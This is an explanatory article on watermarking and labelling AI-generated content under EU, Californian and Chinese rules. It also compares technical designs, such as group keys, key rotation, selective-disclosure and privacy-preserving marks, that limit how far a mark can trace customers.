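Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies whose systems generate text, images, video or sound to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". A zero-bit watermark with one key for all customers can meet this requirement. It also reveals which company's model was involved, but need not reveal anything about the customer. Systems that were already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

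The Act doesn't prescribe a method, so six independent experts set out methods in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026. Signing is voluntary for companies, and the Commission says the code adds no duties beyond those in the Act. In the code, "will" introduces what signatories must do, while "encouraged" and "may" introduce options.

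The code combines metadata with watermarks. Metadata is information attached to a file, like the date and camera model in a photograph, while a watermark is part of the content itself. If someone copies a paragraph from a Word document into a forum post, they copy the watermark with the text but leave out the file's metadata. Anyone can usually read a file's metadata, but reading a watermark normally requires a key.

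Under sub-measure 1.1.1, signatories use the metadata to record whether AI generated or manipulated the content. This applies to every format that can hold metadata, including PDF and Word files. Signatories also add a timestamp and a digital signature so that others can check who made the record and whether anyone has changed it. The code encourages them to include the names of the company and the AI system, "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". If personal information is strictly necessary, or the customer asks for it, the company must follow EU data protection law and should preferably put the information in a separate field.

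Sub-measure 1.1.2 adds an imperceptible watermark. Plain text can't hold metadata, so the watermark alone is enough there. The code exempts very short text but requires a watermark in plain text "longer than 200 tokens", while accepting that it may be less reliable than in much longer text. The forum paragraph, at exactly 200 tokens, falls just outside this rule. The limit is close to the 170 tokens needed to find one known key under the idealised assumptions used earlier. Reading a 28-bit account number took 2,400 tokens under those assumptions, so a text barely long enough to need a mark is far too short to carry an account number reliably.

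The code doesn't prohibit payloads or separate keys for each account. However, Measure 2.3 requires detection results to include any additional information "available in the watermark or in the metadata". Read literally, this would require a company that embedded account numbers to show them to everyone who ran its detector, which would be hard to reconcile with data protection law. Separate keys would avoid this conflict because the text would contain no account number to display. The detector could report only that it had found a mark, while the company privately recorded whose key had matched.

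Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, argues that techniques for encoding longer messages "fall outside the scope of AI Act Article 50" because they do more than detect AI text. This is an independent expert's reading, not the Commission's official position. It doesn't mean that the law forbids such messages, and Puccetti expects research on them to produce stronger marks. But if the reading is right, a company that embeds account numbers can't cite Article 50 as its reason and would need another legal ground for processing its customers' personal data this way.

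Some text marks may soon carry a short message anyway. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, so that people don't have to try every company's detector on a suspicious text. One option is a "publicly readable signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use. Such a signpost is a payload, although it identifies a company rather than a customer. Ten bits could distinguish a thousand companies, and a majority-vote decoder would need about 670 tokens to read them under the same assumptions as before.

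Companies can also meet the deadline without a signpost, by adopting a standard way to route queries between detectors or by running a shared detector. Puccetti describes a central verifier, set up by a trusted authority, that would check a text for metadata and, if it found none, send the text to every participating company. This would keep the mark minimal. But if a reporter submitted a leaked document, the verifier could send it to a dozen companies, so the rules on what they may do with submitted text are important.

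### Who may run an EU detector, and what they may keep

If the public may see a system's output, the European Commission's code requires the company to give the public a free detector. Sub-measure 2.1.2 makes an exception for watermarks in plain text, because an unreliable result could mislead people. Companies may limit these detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access this way. The restriction is supposed to end once more reliable detectors become standard.

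So the code gives police and reporters the same access, but what they can learn about the customer depends on whether customers share a key.

Sub-measure 2.1.3 protects people who submit content. The company must ensure that the content is "processed for the sole purpose of detecting the markings" and delete it immediately afterwards. Narrow exceptions cover security, keeping the detector working and feedback that users choose to give. The company may keep minimal traffic logs for a limited time, but not a verbatim copy of the text.

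These limits make it harder for a company to build a record of what reporters are checking, but they don't bind the person who submits the text. Subject to data protection law, a platform could run the detector on every new post and keep the results for years. If it also had the separate keys and the mapping, this would be the monitoring that Aremu and colleagues warn about.

Under sub-measure 1.1.3, a company may log its outputs and compare suspicious texts with them, but only in addition to marking. These logs must be "limited to the output data", and customers must have control over what the company logs and how long it keeps it. The code also rules out any general commitment to retain prompts. A stored reply with no account attached could confirm that the model wrote the forum paragraph, but not for whom. These limits apply only to logs kept for detection. A company that saves chatbot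 conversations so that customers can reopen them already has a record linking each reply to an account.

### California requires an identifier, but not in text

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and later postponed it to 2 August 2026. An amendment known as SB 1000 then rewrote much of it on 30 September, with immediate effect. The amended text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, requires a hidden disclosure in "any image, video, or audio content" that a company's system creates or alters, apart from minor changes such as cropping. As far as technically feasible, the disclosure must convey:

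- the company's name
- the name and version of the AI system
- the date and time
- "a unique identifier"
- whether the system created the content or altered it.

The disclosure must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". A zero-bit watermark can't hold all this, but an image has ample room for a multi-bit one. The Act also lets the disclosure link to a permanent web page, so the image might need to carry only a short address, with the details stored online. The company that runs the page could then see when someone looked up a particular image.

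California's Act exempts text, so it can't be what led Anthropic to watermark Claude's text, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out. In the California State Senate's press release *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the group that drafted the EU's marking rules call the two sets of rules "aligned". Both require hidden marks and free detectors, and both took effect on 2 August, although the press release's title says August 1. But California requires a picture's mark to include an identifier and a time, and requires no mark in text, while the EU requires a mark in both and leaves the details of origin optional.

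California changed its treatment of personal data in September. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) defined "personal provenance data" to include unique device, system or service information that was "reasonably capable of being associated with a particular user". The act barred detection tools from outputting such data, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. SB 1000 dropped the term. The tool must now withhold "personal information" unless the person expressly agreed to include it after being warned that it can't be retracted from copies already in circulation. The older definition excluded anything inside a digital signature, even a user's name. The new rule has no such exclusion, which is an improvement for anyone whose software signs files in their name.

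Both versions regulate what the public tool displays, so a company may embed an identifier that its own staff can match to a customer, provided the tool doesn't reveal who the customer is. But SB 1000 forbids the company to use personal information from content that people submit to the tool, except as the Act strictly requires. A company therefore shouldn't use its tool to track where a customer's pictures turn up. The rule doesn't clearly cover a picture that reaches the company another way, such as through a police request.

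### China requires a company code and a content number

China's rules cover text as well as pictures and sound, and they require providers to record the content's origin in its metadata. Under Article 5 of the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025, AGORA's English version), this hidden label must include "the service providers' name or code, and the content reference number". The article encourages watermarks but doesn't require them. Many services must also add a visible notice, so a chatbot's text may begin or end with the words "AI-generated". Pasting the text into a forum removes the metadata, and the user can leave out the visible notice, although the measures forbid malicious removal.

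A mandatory Chinese technical standard specifies the format of the metadata label. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, the label has separate fields for the company that generated the content and the platform that distributed it, and each adds its own content number. When a file moves to another platform, the new platform's details replace the previous one's, according to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. An investigator with a copy of a viral video can therefore ask the AI company which account generated it and ask the latest platform which account posted it, but the label doesn't list earlier platforms.

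The standard defines the AI company's number as a "unique number assigned by the generation and synthesis service provider to the content", so it identifies the content rather than the customer. If customer 11 generates two pictures and the company gives them the random numbers 58213 and 90746, nobody can tell from these numbers that the same customer requested both. Putting the account number 11 in both pictures would link them.

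A random number identifies the customer only if the company keeps a table linking numbers to accounts. A row such as "58213, account 11, 5 May, 14:03" lets the company find both the account and the exact request, which is more than an account number alone would reveal. If the company deletes the row and has no other record, the number identifies only the picture. But the definition requires only that the number be unique, so a company could instead use 11-0042 for customer 11's forty-second picture, which would reveal the account without a table. California's unique identifier works the same way, and the Act leaves open how companies should construct it.

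How long a company keeps such a table therefore matters as much as what the mark contains. Under Article 9 of China's measures, a company may provide content without the visible label if a customer asks for it, but it must first explain the customer's own labelling duties and must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Conventus Law describes a broader duty to keep logs in China's rules on synthetic media. Article 12 also directs companies to share more label information to prevent and combat crime. The authorities may therefore be able to trace a content number to an account for at least six months, even if the number looks anonymous to the public.

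### When the metadata contains a name

Signed metadata can also identify people directly, without a watermark or a table. Much of the industry uses C2PA, a standard developed by technology companies, to attach a signed history to images and video. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes a hypothetical case from a report by the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA software because her distributors require it, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the setting to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise and sends the clip to a press freedom group, intending to stay anonymous, but the file contains her name.

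The risk that Techdirt discusses under the heading of watermarks comes from metadata, and it differs from the risk of a traceable watermark. Anyone who opens the file's credentials can read the filmmaker's name, without a key or any connection to the software company. She could remove it by stripping the metadata, if she knew it was there. A stranger would need a decoder to read an account number in a watermark, but the watermark could survive copying or compression, and the filmmaker would have no easy way to check for it.

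The same report warns that a government could require journalists to register their identity before their work could carry verified credentials. The C2PA specification would need no change to allow this. People who check a file's credentials may also leave a record of what they looked at. The report does not object to labelling itself, and it favours a distinction that would keep most of labelling's benefits. In comments on a draft of the EU code, WITNESS proposed making information about tools, models and edits mandatory while protecting by default anything that leads back to a person.

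The final code partly follows this advice. It discourages personal information in the metadata but leaves the details of tools and models optional. It also omits an explicit right to redact personal information from a file's history, which WITNESS wanted. This omission makes the advice to store names in a separate field more important, because signatories' terms must forbid customers to remove metadata markings. A separate field would let a filmmaker delete her name without touching the record that AI was involved.

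From January 2027, California law bars large platforms from knowingly stripping digital signatures that follow widely adopted standards, as far as this is technically feasible. The state legislature defines a digital signature as a method that identifies "the user or entity" vouching for the information. If the filmmaker's software signs in her own name, a platform that removes the signature to protect her might be breaking the law.

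### Catching a fraudster without exposing a source

The best argument for traceable marks is that a mark showing only that AI produced an output often doesn't stop the offender. A romance scammer banned from one platform, for example, can move to another. A provider that can identify the scammer's account can stop them from using its chatbot on any platform. The scammer could open a new account with the provider, but that probably takes more effort than joining another platform.

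The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) lists harms that make this argument more pressing. A multinational company lost $25.6 million after scammers staged a video call in which everyone except the victim was fake. At a California middle school, deepfake nude images of 16 pupils circulated among other students. The committee cites these cases in support of labelling, but an "AI-generated" label does little for a girl whose classmates are passing such a picture around. Finding out who made it would help her more. Traceable marks would not always identify the maker, because people who run an open-source model themselves can leave out the mark, and the committee notes that such models have made the technology more accessible.

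Any system that can trace a scammer can also trace a whistleblower who used a chatbot to polish a complaint, and it can implicate the wrong person. Puccetti warns that marks robust enough to survive heavy editing are open to forgery, because someone can change what a text says without destroying the mark. The altered text would falsely appear to come from the company's model if the mark uses a shared key, or from a particular customer if it contains an account number.

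The scam case doesn't require an account number in the text, though, because a shared mark is enough to show which company should search its logs. For a picture, the company can look up the content number. The link to the customer then stays in one place, where the law can require a court order and set a date for deletion. An account number would help mainly if the company had deleted its logs or refused to cooperate, since an investigator with a decoder and the key mapping could identify the account without the company. But a journalist's source has most reason to fear being identified in this way.

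## Designs that limit what a mark reveals

A provider can protect such a source by designing a mark that reveals less to observers. It can vary how many accounts share a key, how long each key stays in use and who can read each part of a payload. It can also use a mark that reveals almost nothing about any single text.

| Design | What it stops | What it doesn't stop | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
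| One key for all accounts | Telling customers apart by the mark | Identification through logs, subject or style | Tracing an account without logs |
| One key per group of accounts | Naming an account from the mark alone | Narrowing the source to a group, then using other clues | Direct tracing to one account |
| One key for many companies | Telling companies apart by the mark | Searching every company's logs | Knowing which company to ask |
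| New keys every month | External observers following an account across months | Internal observers with the table of old and new keys | Checks on old texts, if the provider deletes old keys |
| Public and private payload | The public reading the account number | Reading by anyone with the private key | Some accuracy |
| Trusted third party | The third party seeing customers' prompts | The third party and the companies seeing every text they check | Checks by one company alone |
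| Mark for measuring populations | Reliable judgments about a single text | Evidence building up over many texts by one person | Checks on a single text |

Aremu and colleagues propose shared or group keys, key rotation and limits on access to detectors, but they didn't test any of them. The estimates for group keys and rotation below are therefore calculations based on the same idealised assumptions as before.

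### One key for everyone, or one per group

If all accounts share one key, neither kind of observer can use the mark to tell customers apart. However, a provider that has deleted its logs can then no longer trace a text to an account.

Group keys are a compromise in which many accounts share each key. Suppose a provider randomly assigns 1,000 keys to 1,000,000 accounts, so each key belongs to about 1,000 accounts. Finding the right key gives 10 of the 20 bits needed to identify an account. The search takes 1,000 detector runs, compared with a million if every account had its own key. For a 95% chance of finding the key, with an overall false-positive rate of 1%, the text needs about 380 tokens instead of 575.

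Other clues can shrink a group of 1,000 accounts. Suppose the forum paragraph is in Danish and 2% of the company's customers write in Danish, which leaves about 20 accounts. If the paragraph also describes night shifts in a hospital, and one in 20 of those customers works in a hospital, about one account is left.

A group key protects people even less if they are already under suspicion. Suppose an investigator has a list of 50 suspects that includes the writer, and can look up each suspect's key. The chance that none of the other 49 shares the writer's key is 0.999⁴⁹, or about 95%, so a group key identifies the writer almost as reliably as a separate key for each account would.

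An outside observer who learns a key's pattern from one customer's signed reviews can't use the pattern alone to tell that customer's anonymous texts from those of the other 999 customers who share the key. But an observer who knows that several customers share the key can learn the pattern from more examples by combining their texts.

The way the provider forms the groups also affects what a mark reveals. If it gave each newspaper its own key, a match would show which newsroom a leaked text came from. Assigning accounts to groups at random avoids this.

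### One key for many companies

A key shared by several companies wouldn't work with most text marks, even if the companies all used the same method, because the detectors count tokens and each model divides text into tokens differently. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) gives the example of the word "watermark", which is one token for Qwen2.5, two for OpenLLaMA ("water" and "mark") and three for TinyLlama ("wat", "erm" and "ark"). A green-list detector found 99.6% of marked texts when it used the right token divisions, but less than 2% when it used another model's, barely more than its false-positive rate of 1%.

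ByteMark avoids this problem by using bytes, the units in which computers store text. An ordinary English letter takes one byte, and other characters may take several. Before each new token, the software does the following:

1. It feeds the shared key and up to eight preceding bytes into a pseudorandom function, which gives each possible next byte a score between 0 and 1.
2. It works through each candidate token byte by byte and averages the scores.
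3. It adds 2 to the logits of the quarter of the vocabulary with the highest averages.
4. It samples a token as usual.

The detector needs only the text, the key and the published rules. It averages the scores of the text's bytes, counting each combination of context and byte once. With m combinations and an average of ū, the result is

z = √(12m) · (ū − ½)

Unmarked text averages 0.5. A passage with 400 combinations and an average of 0.57 has a z of 4.85.

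In tests on three small open models, one detector found about 99.5% of marked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. OpenLLaMA ran at 97.4% of its normal speed while adding the mark. When the three models took turns writing a text, the signal continued from one model's passage to the next. If another participating model rewords a marked text, it adds the mark again. Rewording by a model outside the scheme can weaken the mark badly. After rewording by Dipper, a paraphrasing model, a marked text scored higher than a human-written one only 75% of the time.

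A match shows that some participating model was involved, but not which one. This hides the company as well as the customer, so a filter for AI text can use the scheme easily, but an investigator no longer knows whose logs to search.

The scheme also gives many parties the same secret key. Wang and Li warn that losing the key would expose every participant's mark at once. And a shared key doesn't stop a company from adding a second mark of its own that does identify customers.

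### Changing the keys

If account 11 gets a new key every month, an external observer who has learned January's pattern can't use it to recognise February's texts and has to collect new examples. A customer who publishes ten signed texts a day provides about 300 a month, far fewer than the 4,000 per account that the classifier needed to reach 73% accuracy in the sixteen-account experiment. But a company that publishes thousands of signed texts a month would gain little protection.

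Rotating keys each month doesn't hinder an internal observer who has the table of old and new keys. That observer can test a text with both months' keys and still identify the customer. Deleting the table helps only if nobody can rebuild it. If the software computes each monthly key from a master secret, the account number and the date, anyone with the master secret can recreate the table.

Giving each of 180 million accounts a new key every month produces 2.16 billion keys in a year. Searching them all would take one processor 25 days, instead of 50 hours with one key per account, and the text would need about 780 tokens instead of 715. If the provider deletes old keys completely, nobody can use them to trace old texts, but it also becomes impossible to check whether the model wrote those texts.

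Moving accounts between groups can undo the protection of group keys. If the provider with 1,000 groups reshuffles the accounts every month, account 11 shares its January key with about 999 others and its February key with a different 999. On average, only one other account is in both groups. If an anonymous blogger publishes a long enough post in each month, an internal observer can narrow the source to about two accounts. Keeping the same accounts together prevents this, though an observer with the table can then follow the whole group from month to month.

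### Showing only part of a payload

With most multi-bit marks, anyone who can decode part of the payload can decode all of it. A provider might want the public to see which model wrote a text, but only a few authorised people to see the account number. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, HeRo, that makes this possible by using separate keys for the public and private parts.

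To choose each token, the software divides the vocabulary into 20 chunks and adds up the probabilities in each. It selects a chunk using random numbers determined by the public key and the public part of the message. It then selects a token within that chunk using random numbers determined by the private key and the private part. Both selections use Aaronson's sampling method.

Suppose one chunk contains "mild" (40%) and "cold" (10%), and another contains "sunny" (30%) and "wet" (20%). The public step selects each chunk 50% of the time. In the second chunk, the private step selects "sunny" 60% of the time and "wet" 40%. "Sunny" therefore keeps its original probability of 30%, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

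A reader with only the public key can see that "sunny" belongs to the second chunk and use this to decode the public message. Without the private key, the choice of "sunny" over "wet" looks random. In tests, readers without that key got about 50% of the private bits right, no better than guessing.

The two parts have to share the same limited freedom of word choice, which reduces accuracy. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B with a 24-bit message, using the most accurate version of each kind.

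| | One part, one key | Public and private parts |
|---|---|---|
| Bits right in 200 tokens | 98.1% | 92.5% |
| Bits right in 400 tokens | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| Bits right in 200 tokens after random replacement of 10% | 89.8% | 80.0% |

If errors were independent, the decoder would recover all 24 bits from about 63% of 200-token texts when the mark has one part, but from only 15% when it has two. The private half has only 12 bits, enough for 4,096 accounts. More chunks would make the public part easier to read and the private part harder to read. Marking hardly changed the quality of the text and added only 4–5% to generation time.

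The evidence for secrecy is narrower than the evidence for accuracy. The proof assumes that, without the private key, every possible private message fits the text equally well, which is close to the conclusion itself. It also covers only one text. A private number that never changes, like any fixed payload, might leave a pattern that someone with many texts from one account could learn to recognise without decoding the number. Chen and colleagues tested whether readers could decode the private bits, but did not test whether they could link texts. The split gives no protection against a provider or authority that holds the private key.

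### A third party between companies

Companies could instead divide the work of reading a mark with an outside organisation. *CredID* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system in which a trusted third party gives each model company a secret identity. To mark a reply, the company sends the third party details such as the model's name, its version and the time, but not the customer's prompt. The third party computes a seed from the secret identity and returns only the seed, which the company uses to decide which words to favour.

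To check a text, the third party sends it to the companies with a list of possible seeds. Each company scores the seeds and reports back, and the third party looks up the identity behind the best match. The third party never sees prompts or the models' probabilities, but it and all the participating companies see the text under investigation. Puccetti's central verifier has the same drawback for a reporter with a leaked document.

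The test used 250 human-written texts and 250 from each of three models, all 200 tokens long. With one company checking, the system correctly identified an average of 95.4% of the models' texts. Joint checking raised this to 98.5% and correctly classified all the human texts. After the team deleted one continuous half of each text, joint checking identified 95.1%, compared with 89.7% for one company. This kind of deletion damages the mark less than scattered edits would, because most of the remaining words keep their context.

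The mark raised perplexity by less than 10% on average. Checking could take a lot of computation, because every company has to score every possible message. The test used 20-bit messages, which allow about a million values. But if the third party needs to distinguish only a dozen companies, it can send a dozen seeds.

In this test, the identity belonged to a company, so a match didn't reveal the customer. But if the third party issued a different seed for every request, a company could record each seed with the account that made the request. The third party couldn't prevent the company from keeping this key mapping.

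### Measuring AI text without judging each text

Many questions about AI output don't concern any particular author. A preprint server may want to know what share of its papers AI wrote, and a music service may ask the same about its songs. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, argue that watermarks suit such questions better than they suit judgments about single items. They compare this use to testing a city's wastewater for a disease, which shows how far it has spread without testing each resident. Watermark evidence is statistical, and errors that would be serious for one accused writer matter less in an estimate for thousands of texts.

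An ordinary watermark can supply these estimates, but not privately. A platform that runs a detector on every post to find the total also gets a result for each post, and could keep it. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, designed a mark that remains weak for any one text. It satisfies a form of local differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can reveal. For every key k and every text y, the guarantee is

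e^(−ε) · p(y) ≤ Pr[y | k] ≤ e^ε · p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability that the unmarked model would write y in reply to the prompt, and Pr[y | k] is the probability with the mark. A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 1, the mark can raise or lower a text's probability by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. A green list soon exceeds this limit. If it raises the chance of a green token from 50% to 88%, two green tokens in a row are 3.1 times as likely as without the mark.

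The design borrows from randomized response, a survey method from 1965. Suppose researchers ask about illegal drug use, and a random device makes 73% of drug users and 27% of nonusers answer "yes". Nobody's answer reveals much, but if 36% of all answers are "yes", the researchers can estimate that (0.36 − 0.27) / (0.73 − 0.27), or about 20%, of respondents have used drugs.

For AI text, the software plays the part of the random device:

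1. The model writes a complete reply.
2. The software uses a secret key to colour the whole reply green or red, with equal probability.
3. If the reply is green, the customer receives it. If it is red, the customer receives it with probability e^(−ε), which is 37% at ε = 1.
4. Otherwise the software discards the reply and tries again, up to a limit of 20 attempts.

At ε = 1, about 73% of marked replies are green, compared with 50% of other texts. Suppose a forum has 2,000 posts and 1,116 of them, or 55.8%, are green. The estimated share of marked posts is (0.558 − 0.5) / (0.731 − 0.5), or about 25%. A green post then has a 33% chance of being marked and a red one a 15% chance. Even someone with the key therefore has far too little evidence to accuse anyone. Distribution-preserving and undetectable marks don't offer this protection, because a key holder can still detect individual marked texts.

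Han and Hashimoto tested the mark with four models and 20 keys, on sets of 2,000 short web-style texts of which 10% to 90% were marked. At ε = 1, the typical error was about 4.4 percentage points, and the estimates had almost no bias on average. At ε = 2, most errors were smaller, and 90% of estimates were within about 4 points of the true share. The model wrote only about 1.5 replies for each one it delivered at ε = 1, and about two at higher values. The unmarked texts came from the same models, so the test didn't include human writing, but the key should colour human texts at random too.

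In a harder test that used only 100 essays at a time, all answering the same question, the typical error at ε = 2 rose to about 11 points. That is accurate enough to tell a class where a few students used AI from one where most did, but not to identify which students did. Estimates for programs were less reliable, because a model often gives similar answers to the same programming problem. If a common answer happens to be red, every copy of it is red, and the errors no longer cancel out. Making more than half of all possible texts green reduces this bias in large samples but adds random variation.

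Editing is a bigger problem in practice. The colour depends on the exact sequence of tokens, so changing one word gives the text a new random colour. If customers edited half of a forum's AI posts, a true AI share of 25% would look like 12.5%. Han and Hashimoto argue that detailed tracking encourages people to remove marks. A private mark might give them less reason to do so, but ordinary corrections would still erase it. The estimate would also leave out AI text from models without the mark.

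The guarantee also weakens as one person publishes more. At ε = 1, someone with 50 unedited marked posts would average about 37 green ones, compared with 25 for someone who never used the model. That difference is 3.3 standard deviations, enough for a key holder to suspect that the person uses AI. Han and Hashimoto acknowledge that their mark doesn't guarantee privacy over unlimited requests by one user.

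Such a mark would also be hard to reconcile with the detectability rule in the EU's AI Act. A company could add an ordinary watermark to comply, but then anyone with that watermark's key could again judge individual texts.
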